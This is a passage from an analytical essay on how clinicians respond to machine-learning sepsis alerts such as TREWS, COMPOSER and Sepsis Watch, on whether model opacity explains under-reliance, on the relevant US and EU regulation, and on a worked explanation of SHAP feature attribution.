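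During six weeks of the alert period, the hospital also surveyed the staff who received alerts. *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues, 2019) reports responses from nurses for 180 of 362 alerts and from prescribers for 107. Within six hours, 42% of the nurses and 16% of the prescribers called the alert helpful, but only 30% of nurses and 9% of prescribers said it had changed the patient's care. Few had found anything new when they responded (24% of nurses and 13% of prescribers), and most had not changed their view of the patient's risk.

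These answers could reflect aversion, but the timing of the alerts is a simpler explanation. The prescribers believed that 40% of the patients already had sepsis when the alert arrived, so it often gave them no new information. Other alerts came too early to act on. Only 11% of flagged patients met the study's criteria for severe sepsis or shock at the time of the alert, and 30% did within 48 hours. In the meantime, the clinician had a warning about someone who looked stable and no instructions beyond assessing the patient at the bedside.

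Giannini and colleagues list several possible reasons for the weak results. Perhaps the most important, in their view, is that the model added little to what the clinical teams had already predicted. The alert included recent laboratory results and 48 hours of vital signs but did not show which variables had triggered it. They also suggest that this opacity may have reduced trust, but they did not test the idea.

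### Alerts that clinicians used

Johns Hopkins introduced a sepsis system with much higher uptake, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), at five hospitals in stages from 2018. It applies machine learning to vital signs, laboratory results, clinical notes and medical history. When it flags a patient, an icon appears in the clinician's patient list. The clinician can keep working or click through to a page showing the factors behind the alert, the estimated likelihood of severe sepsis and of death, and the status of any sepsis treatment. The clinician is then asked whether the patient has sepsis now.

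Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 hospital encounters and flagged 31,591 of them. It caught 82% of the 9,805 that later met criteria for sepsis. About 25% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis, compared with 14% in the example. The sepsis rate and the sensitivity were almost the same in both cases. The share was higher for TREWS because it wrongly flagged about 5% of patients without sepsis, while the model in the example flagged 10%.

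Doctors and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, entered a judgement for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. The 89% includes judgements that disagreed with the alert, so supporters of the system can cite it as evidence of adoption but not of agreement. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the cases they judged and, by the definition used for drug alerts, overrode the other 62%.

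The Hopkins figures also allow an approximate split of those decisions by whether the alert was true. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts they judged for patients who met the sepsis criteria. Subtracting these alerts and confirmations from the totals leaves about 5,300 confirmations among some 20,600 alerts for other patients, or roughly 25%. Clinicians were therefore almost three times as likely to accept a true alert as a false one, and about seven in eight of their dismissals were for patients without sepsis. This pattern is much closer to ward A's than to ward B's.

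The match is probably not quite as good as it looks. The criteria for sepsis depended partly on orders that indicate a suspected infection. A doctor who confirmed an alert was more likely to place such orders, which made the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case. The opposite error is also possible, because the page asked whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, and a doctor could correctly answer no about someone who developed it hours later.

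Clinicians still dismissed about 29% of the true alerts, affecting roughly 2,200 patients, and these dismissals are the most likely cases of under-reliance. To find out why, the Hopkins researchers studied 2,463 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert, whose alert got a response within three hours, and who later received a substantial course of antibiotics. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts. Dismissal was more likely in the evening and at night, and when the patient was younger, lacked key symptoms of sepsis, or was severely ill in other ways. It was less likely among clinicians who worked in the emergency department or had recently dealt with another TREWS alert.

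Some of these patterns look like clinical reasoning that went wrong in hard cases. A patient without fever or a fast heart rate doesn't look septic, and in a very sick patient the abnormal results could have other explanations. The night-time pattern persisted after the researchers adjusted for how the patient presented, so workload may be part of the reason. Clinicians were also less likely to respond promptly in units with many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which may be a sign of fatigue.

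Among patients with sepsis, the median time from a TREWS alert to an antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it or did not respond in that time. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because a doctor who confirms sepsis believes the patient has it and might have ordered antibiotics quickly without any alert. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) summarises a later finding that patients whose TREWS alerts were confirmed by a provider had lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays, but the same problem affects that finding. The university and two of the researchers behind the adoption figures are entitled to revenue from the system's licence.

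Boussina and colleagues' own system, COMPOSER, is a neural network that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis within the next four hours. It went live in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health in December 2022. Its main safeguard, which Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, is to check whether a patient resembles the cases it learned from. If the data look erroneous or unfamiliar, it returns "indeterminate" instead of a score. The alert threshold is set to catch 80% of sepsis cases, and in earlier testing about 20% of alerts at that threshold were correct.

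When a nurse opens the chart, the alert appears with the top reasons for it. The nurse can reply that there is no sign of infection, that treatment or a work-up is already in progress, or that they will notify a doctor immediately. Each nurse saw fewer than two alerts a month on average. Nurses chose to notify a doctor in about 55% of cases and left without answering in only 5.9%.

That response rate doesn't prove that nurses relied on the alerts appropriately either. If only 20 of every 100 alerts were true, as in the earlier testing, at least 35 of the 55 that nurses passed on to a doctor were false. Passing them on may still be sensible, because asking a doctor to take a look is a much smaller step than starting treatment. Boussina and colleagues did not measure what happened to patients without sepsis, such as how many received antibiotics they didn't need. They surveyed nurses before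 the launch to learn what they needed, but afterwards they report only how nurses answered the alerts, not what nurses thought of them.

In the five months after COMPOSER's launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with 10.3% in the nearly two years before. Boussina and colleagues estimate a larger benefit of 1.9 percentage points, equivalent to 22 lives, because they compared the 9.5% with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted for those months without COMPOSER. The model adjusted for factors such as the season and patients' age and existing illnesses. More than half of the estimated benefit depends on its prediction. The uncertainty range is 0.3 to 3.5 points, and the fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

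The share of patients who received the full set of recommended early treatments also rose, to 53.4%, compared with a predicted 48.4%. Patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse had promised to notify a doctor. This is consistent with the alerts helping, although nurses presumably made that promise more often for patients who looked ill.

### Whether the displayed reasons made the difference

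TREWS and COMPOSER displayed reasons for their alerts and the Penn system did not, but the three systems also differed in many other ways, so the reasons may not explain the difference in reception. Neither validation of Epic's model reports what clinicians saw beside the score.

| System | Display | How it reached staff | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were true | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
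| Penn | Recent laboratory results and vital signs, but no reasons | Alert to nurses, text message to prescribers | 26% | 29% | 42% of nurses and 16% of prescribers called it helpful |
| TREWS | Factors behind the alert, estimated risks, treatment status | Icon in the patient list | 82% | 25% | Clinicians judged 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those |
| COMPOSER | The model's top reasons | Alert when a nurse opened the chart | 80% | 20% | Nurses promised to notify a doctor for about 55% |

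The Penn system had the highest share of true alerts, so false alarms alone cannot explain its poor reception. Each team defined sepsis differently, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. How much staff already knew about the patients may matter more. Penn's patients had been in hospital for at least a day, and their teams had often formed a view of them. COMPOSER ran only in emergency departments, where most TREWS patients also had their first alert, and staff there know much less about each patient. COMPOSER also withheld the alert if the patient had already started the standard sepsis treatment, while at Penn 27% of flagged patients already had orders suggesting that someone suspected sepsis.

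The responses in the last column also aren't equivalent, because Penn asked clinicians for their opinions while Hopkins and San Diego counted clicks. Many of the Penn clinicians who called the alert unhelpful may still have gone to see the patient, and nobody knows how many Hopkins clinicians would have called TREWS helpful.

Training and workflow changed along with the software. At Hopkins, educators met staff at each hospital, recruited local clinicians to promote the system, ran a pilot, and sent weekly emails about how each unit was using it. At one hospital, TREWS replaced a rule-based pop-up, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study with its users. Clinicians there got a new model, a less intrusive alert and a list of reasons at the same time. During about six months of preparation by the San Diego team, physicians reviewed silent alerts and nurses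 suggested design changes. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* describes the same uncertainty about another early warning system, whose effect researchers have not separated from that of changes in care made alongside it.

The Hopkins results show that factors other than the display affected how people responded. Every TREWS user had access to the same page of reasons, yet emergency clinicians were 22% more likely than others to respond within three hours, and people who had recently dealt with an alert were also more likely to do so. The reasons could still have helped everyone equally. To test whether they helped, a hospital would have to show them to only some clinicians, chosen at random, keep the model, threshold, alert and training the same for everyone, and record which alerts were correct.

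A trial that randomises access to a whole tool cannot separate the effect of its display from the effect of its prediction. In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, for example, doctors treated 76 kidney transplant patients either as usual or with access to a model that predicted the risk of losing the transplant. About 40% of patients in each group reported talking with their doctor about what treatment they could have if the transplant failed, and few doctors seem to have used the tool.

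*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* comes closer to isolating the effect of an explanation. It compared clinicians' insulin-dosing decisions in four scenarios: without AI, with a recommended dose alone, with a dose and an explanation, and with a deliberately faulty explanation. The dose alone did little to improve their accuracy, while adding a reasonable explanation improved it significantly. Insulin dosing differs from answering a sepsis alert, though. Clinicians expect to choose a dose and have a reason to study the recommendation, whereas a sepsis alert arrives during other work and is usually false.

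## Opacity, and whether it causes the reluctance

Step 2 of the argument is that clinicians ignore good algorithms because they cannot see what the output is based on. Giannini and colleagues suggested this as one reason for the weak results of their alerts at the University of Pennsylvania, but did not test it. Many clinicians say they want to see the basis for an output, but the evidence that they hold back because they can't see it is much weaker.

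### Why a model is opaque

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity. A company may keep its method secret. Users may lack the training to read code or statistics. Or the model may be too complex for anyone to follow, even if the company is open about it and the reader is well trained.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model is opaque in all of these ways. The company owns it, and few nurses have studied tree ensembles. A data scientist with the full code could trace one patient's 66 inputs through every tree and still have no usable explanation of why the score was 30 and not 20. Burrell attributes this last difficulty to a mismatch between how people reason and how such models calculate across many variables at once.

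A dashboard can reduce secrecy a little by revealing some of the inputs. But the vendor decides what it shows, and the attribution bars don't describe the training data or the error rate. Outside testing reveals more, because it can measure how often a model is wrong without access to its internals, as the University of Michigan team did with the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

A feature-attribution dashboard probably helps most when a model is opaque because the reader lacks training, since bars are easier to read than code. The reader still has to learn that the bars start from an average risk, not from zero.

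Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, call a model a glass box if users can trace every prediction it makes and a black box if they can't. Developers usually explain a black box one prediction at a time, using an explanation separate from the model. A feature-attribution chart is one such explanation, so it leaves the model as hard to follow as before.

### Clinicians do ask for reasons

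Physicians wanted computers to explain their advice before hospitals used machine learning. Teach and Shortliffe surveyed physicians for *An Analysis of Physician Attitudes Regarding Computer-Based Clinical Consultation Systems* (1981) and found that they rated the ability to explain advice as the most important attribute of such a system. Shortliffe had earlier developed MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics by applying hundreds of if-then rules. A doctor who asked for an explanation could read the rule MYCIN was applying. A tree ensemble has no comparable rule to display, so feature attribution does not supply what those physicians wanted.

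Recent research finds the same demand. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports on an expert group that the UK's medicines regulator convened. It cites studies in which clinicians valued knowing a system's reasoning, particularly when its recommendation surprised them.

Surprise also matters in a study of HIV care. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed a prototype to 16 people who care for patients with HIV in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The tool is meant to predict viral failure, which happens when treatment stops keeping the virus suppressed. Participants saw three example patients at low, medium and high risk, with a breakdown of the risk from LIME, another feature-attribution method. One participant said they would open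 the explanation only if the tool's risk level differed from their own impression. Wu and colleagues conclude that clinicians want explanations mainly when they disagree with the output, but they quote only this participant on the point.

Others wanted the breakdown so that they could act on it. One participant said that if homelessness accounted for a large part of a patient's risk, a social worker could look for housing. This assumes that whatever raised the prediction also causes the treatment to fail, which may not be true. Another said she would trust the tool more if she knew how it calculated the risk and defined viral failure, though a bar chart would not give her the definition. Participants also found the timeline hard to read because it numbered the visits instead of dating them.

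The prototype was a mock-up with fixed risk levels, and the participants knew it. They were therefore describing what they would want from a tool they had never seen succeed or fail with a patient.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 doctors and nurses from Australian intensive care units. They conclude that explanations help to establish trust in a new tool and matter less as clinicians gain experience with it. The claim about experience is a plausible forecast, but the study did not observe it, because none of the 14 had used an AI-driven tool. Eleven had used simpler decision support, and three still worked with paper charts.

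Rahman and colleagues also showed participants warnings that a patient would deteriorate, each with two explanations from different methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but the second method's three factors did not include it. The mismatch did not much bother participants as long as the warning was right, and they would have examined the patient anyway. That is sensible, but it is a problem for step 2, because people who would do the same thing whichever explanation they saw are not waiting for an explanation before they act. All the warnings in the exercise were correct, so it does not show how participants would have handled a false one.

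The interviews most favourable to feature attribution come from an online mental health clinic in Denmark. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) had psychologists try out a model that predicts which of four treatment programmes suits a patient. The screen showed which questionnaire answers counted for and against each prediction, and how uncertain the model was. The psychologists found the display similar to their own reasoning, and it helped them trust the model. They limited that trust to low-risk uses, such as screening before an interview, and wanted ongoing data on the model's performance. They also worked through invented records with a researcher beside them, so they had far more time to study the display than a nurse has when a pop-up appears.

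### Clinicians who managed without them

The 13 physicians and 7 nurses interviewed for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* relied on a sepsis model, TREWS, that none of them fully understood. All worked at one Johns Hopkins hospital and had used the model for at least six months. Most could not say how its logic differed from that of the rule-based alert it had replaced, and some wrongly believed that it only checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits. The clinicians still responded to its alerts and treated it as a second pair of eyes. They did not think that understanding its logic for a particular patient would change their decisions.

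The TREWS page gave the interviewees some explanation of its predictions. It listed the measurements in the model and put a star beside the most important ones. The developers chose these by replacing each value with the population average and calculating how much the predicted risk changed. But the interviewees had little time to explore features like this.

The clinicians trusted the system for other reasons. They had watched it work with different kinds of patients, a colleague or department head had recommended it, or they had seen how the developers tested it. Some had asked the developers questions in training sessions. One emergency physician wanted to know which patients the developers had used to build and validate the model, and whether those patients resembled the physician's own.

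The researchers interviewed only people who used the system and agreed to discuss it, so they would have missed any doctor who refused to use TREWS because it was a black box. The research team also included people who had developed the system.

The interviewees' comments about the old alert are harder to explain away. It appeared when a patient met at least two of the four SIRS criteria and had a sign of organ dysfunction, a rule that a nurse could check by hand. Yet all 20 interviewees preferred TREWS. They remembered the old alert as repetitive and often wrong, and one physician complained that it kept prompting for another lactate test. TREWS was also less intrusive, so the change of model was not the only improvement. Still, the interviewees had not liked the old alert even though it was easy to understand.

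Doctors also override most drug-interaction alerts, even though they can see why each alert appeared. Opacity may still make some clinicians less willing to use a model, but removing the opacity does not guarantee acceptance.

### What else puts clinicians off

Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University Hospital, is a better case for studying the effects of opacity, because it gave no reasons for its predictions and some doctors there were unenthusiastic about it. A deep-learning model rated the sepsis risk of every patient in the emergency department each hour. Nurses on a rapid response team monitored the results on a tablet and phoned the emergency physician about anyone at high risk. Sandhu interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the physicians for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020).

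The nurses and physicians both said they did not know enough to judge whether the model was valid, so opacity from lack of training was a real problem. But the nurses spoke well of the model's accuracy, while the physicians trusted it less and had several other complaints.

One physician complained of errors. The physician had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them, and had received false alarms about patients with flare-ups of chronic lung disease. Of the 14 intensive care staff whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed, six said that an accurate prediction mattered more to their trust than an accurate explanation.

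Timing was another reason for reluctance. The Duke physicians found a call useful only if it came after they had examined the patient and before they had thought of sepsis themselves, and it rarely did. One physician said that a call reliably came about an hour after they ordered blood cultures. Without a dashboard, this physician had concluded that the model weighted culture orders heavily, and thought less of it for that. If this was right, a feature-attribution bar labelled "blood culture ordered" would have confirmed the complaint. Alerts can also come too early. The TREWS developers made their alert wait for a sign of organ dysfunction after clinicians said they wanted something they could verify at the bedside.

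The calls also created extra work. Physicians described them as interruptions, and a nurse said it could take an hour or two to reach a physician who was busy with other patients. The 11 Dutch clinicians whom Röber and colleagues interviewed also worried about fitting AI tools into their working day, and explanations add to what clinicians have to read.

Some clinicians feared legal trouble. A Duke nurse recalled that, early on, physicians worried about being sued for malpractice if they decided not to treat a flagged patient who then developed sepsis. In the HIV study, mainly prescribers raised concerns about liability. Röber and colleagues' interviewees were uneasy about taking responsibility for a decision even when they trusted the AI. Explaining an alert might not reassure doctors about liability, since a lawyer could later ask why they dismissed an alert that listed its reasons.

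Finally, clinicians wanted evidence from hospitals like their own. Nine of the 14 Australian interviewees said evidence or clinical usefulness influenced their trust, and one doctor said that proof that the system outperformed clinicians in a similar hospital would persuade them faster. The Duke physicians asked for feedback on the cases they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught. The implementation team had given the nurses data on the programme's success, which may partly explain why the nurses viewed it more favourably than the physicians did, although the nurses had also had more training.

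This evidence is all self-reported, and people can be wrong about their own motives. A doctor who blames false alarms may also dislike being second-guessed by a machine. But judging by clinicians' own accounts, opacity matters less than step 2 implies. It seems to matter most when a tool is new or its output is surprising. Better accuracy, better timing and local results would address more of clinicians' complaints.

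### Whether a doctor should need to know why

Opacity could be a good reason for caution even if it is seldom the actual one. The philosopher Alex John London argues that it isn't, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors are right to use some treatments whose mechanism nobody understands, because studies have shown that they work.
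2. Responsible use of a treatment therefore depends on evidence that it works, and knowing the mechanism is not essential.
3. An opaque prediction model is like such a treatment in the ways that matter.
4. Doctors can therefore use an opaque model responsibly, for the particular tasks on which it has proved accurate.

The first premise is well supported. London's examples include aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium, whose effect on mood is still not fully explained. Treatments based on convincing mechanisms have also done harm. In the 1980s, cardiologists gave certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, reasoning that such heartbeats predict death. A large trial called CAST then found that more patients died on the drugs than on placebo.

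The third premise is the doubtful one. A doctor who prescribes aspirin may not know how it relieves pain but does know that the patient is in pain. A doctor who relies on an opaque sepsis score does not know why the model rates the patient as ill. Blood tests are a closer comparison, since few doctors could describe the chemistry of a lactate assay. But doctors know what the assay measures, and the result means much the same in any competent laboratory. Sepsis models are less consistent between hospitals. The accuracy of the first version of Epic's model varied widely between validations, so evidence from one hospital did not justify using it at another. London's standard, applied strictly, would have justified many of the doctors who ignored that model.

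Durán and Jongsma reach a similar conclusion from a theory of knowledge in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can establish that an algorithm is reliable without seeing inside it, by testing it, checking that small changes in the data don't disrupt it, examining its past record and drawing on expert knowledge. A doctor can therefore be justified in believing the output of an opaque model. Durán and Jongsma also doubt that more transparency would solve the problem, because a method for explaining an algorithm is usually another algorithm, which the doctor would also have to trust.

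Critics of this position point to what a doctor owes the individual patient. Their reply can also be set out in steps:

1. A doctor must be able to justify a decision to the patient it affects.
2. A success rate describes a group, and this patient may differ from the rest of the group.
3. A success rate therefore cannot justify the decision alone, and the doctor needs reasons that apply to this patient.

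Few doctors would dispute the first step. The second is true, but it applies to nearly everything a doctor knows. A fever is a reason to suspect infection in one patient because of what doctors have found in many others. A doctor who cites the fever instead of the score still relies on evidence from a group of other patients, though a different group.

The reply is strongest when the doctor knows something that puts the patient in a narrower group. Suppose the model in the first section, which uses only lactate, heart rate and age, gives 100 patients a 26% risk of sepsis. Ten of them had abdominal surgery yesterday, and only one of those ten has sepsis, because bleeding explains the raised lactate and heart rate in the other nine. The right figure for a patient who has just had surgery is 10%, and a doctor who quotes the model's 26% misinforms her. The doctor can work this out only by knowing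 that the model does not use surgery as an input, and a list of inputs, the same for every patient, is enough to show that.

Attributions for individual patients are more useful when the model has many inputs. If the model already accounts for surgery, a doctor who lowers its risk estimate because of the operation counts the operation twice. A bar for surgery in the attribution chart would show the doctor that the estimate already includes it. Attributions would also show the Duke physician when a high score mostly reflected the physician's own order for blood cultures. Preventing this double counting is a better argument for attributions than restoring trust, and it would sometimes lead doctors to give the score less weight.

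The two sides are also closer than they look. Durán and Jongsma accept that having good grounds for a belief does not by itself justify acting on it. A doctor may have good grounds for believing that a patient's risk is 26%, but neither the model's reliability nor a breakdown of its score settles whether that risk warrants a course of antibiotics. The doctor still has to decide that, with the patient where possible.

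### What the law requires

The US rule that comes closest to requiring explanations is a condition for exemption from medical device regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as medical devices, but Congress has exempted some decision support software for professionals. For software to qualify, its developer must, among other conditions, intend clinicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

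FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends ways for developers to meet this condition, though it is not binding and developers may use other approaches. FDA recommends identifying the inputs, describing in plain language how the algorithm was built and validated, and telling the clinician relevant facts about the case, including any missing data. These recommendations apply however complex or proprietary the software is. Most of them concern the model in general, but FDA also wants clinicians to be able to see how the logic applied to the patient. In one of its examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the condition partly because the clinician cannot find out which key variables influenced the recommendation. Feature attributions could help provide that information.

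Feature-attribution explanations would not exempt a sepsis alert from regulation as a medical device. FDA lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. FDA reasons that a clinician who has to act urgently is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. That is also a reason not to expect much from a bar chart of feature attributions in a pop-up.

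The European Union's AI Act goes further, although the relevant parts do not yet apply. It classes many AI-based medical devices as high-risk, and Article 13 requires their developers to make them transparent enough for hospitals to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain the output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias and override it. Neither article prescribes feature attribution or any other method of explanation.

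The EU has amended the Act to postpone these duties. The changes, known as the Digital Omnibus, were in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The National Law Review gives 2 August 2028 as the new compliance date for AI in products such as medical devices. Stand-alone high-risk systems have until 2 December 2027. European medical-device law still applies in the meantime.

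A third set of rules covers the certification of electronic health record software in the United States, which the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) oversees. A 2023 rule requires developers who supply predictive tools as part of certified software to give users a set of facts about each tool, which ONC calls source attributes and others call a model card. According to Healthcare Dive, these include the tool's proper use, its known risks and how the developer maintains it. The attributes also cover the training data and validation results. Because they describe the tool as a whole, a developer could comply without explaining any individual score.

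ONC is now abolishing this requirement. Its final rule of 28 October 2026 removes all the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, as Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports. The rule takes effect on 28 December. When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Yet the emergency physician at the TREWS hospital wanted to see facts about training and validation. Hospitals can still ask for them when they negotiate a contract.

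## How feature attribution works

Step 3 of the argument is that feature attributions show the grounds for a model's output. The invented patient's predicted risk is 26%, which is 24 percentage points above the ward average of 2%. The bars on the dashboard divide those 24 points among her lactate, heart rate and age.

The usual way to divide a model's prediction among its input features is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). In *Clinical XAI* (2026), Mesinovic and Zhu reviewed 97 studies of explainable risk prediction and found that SHAP with tree ensembles was the most popular choice for data from health records.

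### Why removing one input at a time does not work

Suppose the model predicts the following risks for the patient, depending on which of her three measurements are known:

| Known inputs | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Lactate | 8% |
| Heart rate | 5% |
| Age | 3% |
| Lactate and heart rate | 20% |
| Lactate and age | 10% |
| Heart rate and age | 7% |
| All three | 26% |

If each input's contribution is measured by removing it and seeing how far the prediction falls, the contributions can add up to too much. Removing lactate lowers the risk from 26% to 7%, a contribution of 19 points. By the same method, heart rate contributes 16 points and age 6, for a total of 41, but the prediction is only 24 points above the average. Starting from the average and adding each input on its own gives 6, 3 and 1 points, for a total of only 10.

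Neither method gives the right total because the inputs interact. Lactate alone adds 6 points and heart rate alone adds 3, but together they add 18. The extra 9 points appear only when both inputs are known. The first method removes one input at a time, and it counts those 9 points twice because removing either input loses all of them. The second method adds each input on its own, so it never counts them.

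With real models too, the contributions can add up to more than the prediction. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, applied the removal method to QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. One fictional patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with difficulty swallowing, had a predicted risk of 31.9%. The method attributed 30.8 points to difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to age and 22.1 to indigestion, and the six largest contributions added up to 108. Each figure is a correct measure of how much the risk would change if that one input were different, but the figures are not shares of the 31.9%.

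### The Shapley value

SHAP uses a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley developed in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If the employees arrive one at a time, each gets credit for the rise in profit on arrival. That rise depends on who is already there, so the calculation averages it over every possible order of arrival.

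The invented patient's three inputs can arrive in six orders. Each row below shows how many points each input adds when it arrives.

| Order of arrival | Lactate | Heart rate | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, heart rate, age | 8 − 2 = 6 | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Lactate, age, heart rate | 8 − 2 = 6 | 16 | 2 | 24 |
| Heart rate, lactate, age | 20 − 5 = 15 | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| Heart rate, age, lactate | 26 − 7 = 19 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
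| Age, lactate, heart rate | 10 − 3 = 7 | 16 | 1 | 24 |
| Age, heart rate, lactate | 26 − 7 = 19 | 4 | 1 | 24 |
| Average | 12 | 9 | 3 | 24 |

Lactate adds 6 points when it comes first and 19 when it comes last, because it interacts with heart rate, which is already included by then. Its contributions across the six orderings sum to 72, for an average of 12. The dashboard would show bars of 12, 9 and 3.

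The general formula groups together the orders in which the same inputs come before the one in question:

φ(i) = sum over every set S without i of: [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here φ(i) is the share of input i, n is the number of inputs, and S is a set of inputs already known, with |S| members. v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is the change in the prediction when i is added to S. With three inputs, the first bracket is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member and 1/3 when it has two. For lactate, the formula gives 6/3 + 15/6 + 7/6 + 19/3 = 12, as before.

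### Why this formula and no other

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the payoff has all four of these properties:

- The shares add up to the whole difference.
- Two inputs that always make the same contribution get the same share.
- An input that never changes the prediction gets zero.
- If one model's output is the sum of two others', its attributions are the sums of theirs.

The patient's numbers illustrate the proof. Her 24 points split into seven pieces. Lactate alone accounts for 6, heart rate alone for 3 and age alone for 1. The interaction between lactate and heart rate accounts for 9, each of the other two pairs for 1, and the interaction among all three for the last 3. Inputs that play no part in a piece get none of it (the third property), and those that do take part split it equally (the first two). The fourth property allows the results to be added up. Lactate therefore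 gets its own 6, half of 9, half of 1 and a third of 3, which again totals 12. Only half of the lactate bar comes from lactate alone, which the dashboard does not show. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, developed a version that reports the interactions between pairs of inputs separately.

Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from slightly different properties. One is consistency, which means that if developers change a model so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share must not fall. An earlier shortcut for tree models lacked this property. According to Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, the shortcut used only the order in which the tree checked the inputs, and gave too little credit to those it checked first.

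The equal split can still produce surprising results. In one of Lundberg and Lee's tests, three men answer questions and are jointly paid one dollar for each point of the highest individual score. They score 5, 4 and 0, so they earn $5. The Shapley shares are $3, $2 and nothing. The second man gets $2, even though the group would have earned just as much without him, because he arrives before the best scorer in half of the possible orders. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 online volunteers to divide the money, and their answers agreed better with SHAP than with the rival methods. An attribution chart for a patient can likewise show a large bar for a finding whose removal would leave the risk score unchanged.

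### What it means for an input to be unknown

The proof takes the eight predicted risks as given, but someone has to decide how to calculate them. Most models cannot run with the heart rate missing, so the software has to fill in something. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the choice of what to fill in is often the most consequential one in the method.

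One option is a fixed baseline. For QCancer, Rago and colleagues used a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker with a body mass index of 25, of the same sex as the patient. A 40-year-old patient's age therefore gets an attribution of zero, however heavily the algorithm relies on age, and sex gets zero for every patient. Chen, Covert and colleagues show how arbitrary a baseline can be by comparing two models that make identical predictions but code sex differently. With a baseline of all zeros, being male gets an attribution of zero if male is coded as 0, but −10 if male is coded as 1.

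The more common option is to average over a background population. To calculate the 8% for "lactate known", the software keeps the patient's lactate, takes the heart rate and age from a background patient, and runs the model. It repeats this with many background patients and averages the predictions. The 2% for "none" is the average prediction for the background patients themselves.

The choice of background changes the explanation, even for the same patient and model. If the developers used patients already under investigation for infection, the average predicted risk might be 15%, leaving only 11 percentage points to explain. A lactate that is high for the ward might also be ordinary for that group, so the bars could look quite different.

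Developers must also choose which background patients to borrow values from. Interventional averaging borrows from all of them, whatever their lactate level. This can produce combinations that hardly exist, such as a very large waist with a very low body mass index, for which the model's predictions may be meaningless. Conditional averaging borrows only from patients who resemble this one on the known inputs. The combinations are realistic, but the averages are harder to estimate, and inputs the model never uses can get credit.

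Suppose a model uses only lactate, and predicts 12% for a patient when the average prediction is 2%. Her heart rate is fast, and patients with fast heart rates tend to have higher lactates, so the model's average prediction for them is 6%. Interventional averaging gives lactate all 10 percentage points of the difference and heart rate none. With conditional averaging, adding heart rate before lactate raises the expected prediction from 2% to 6%, while adding it after lactate changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives heart rate 2 points and lactate 8, even though the model doesn't use heart rate.

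Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in survey data on 25,535 people. They built a model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, and interventional averaging gave it no credit. Conditional averaging gave it some because it is correlated with the model's inputs.

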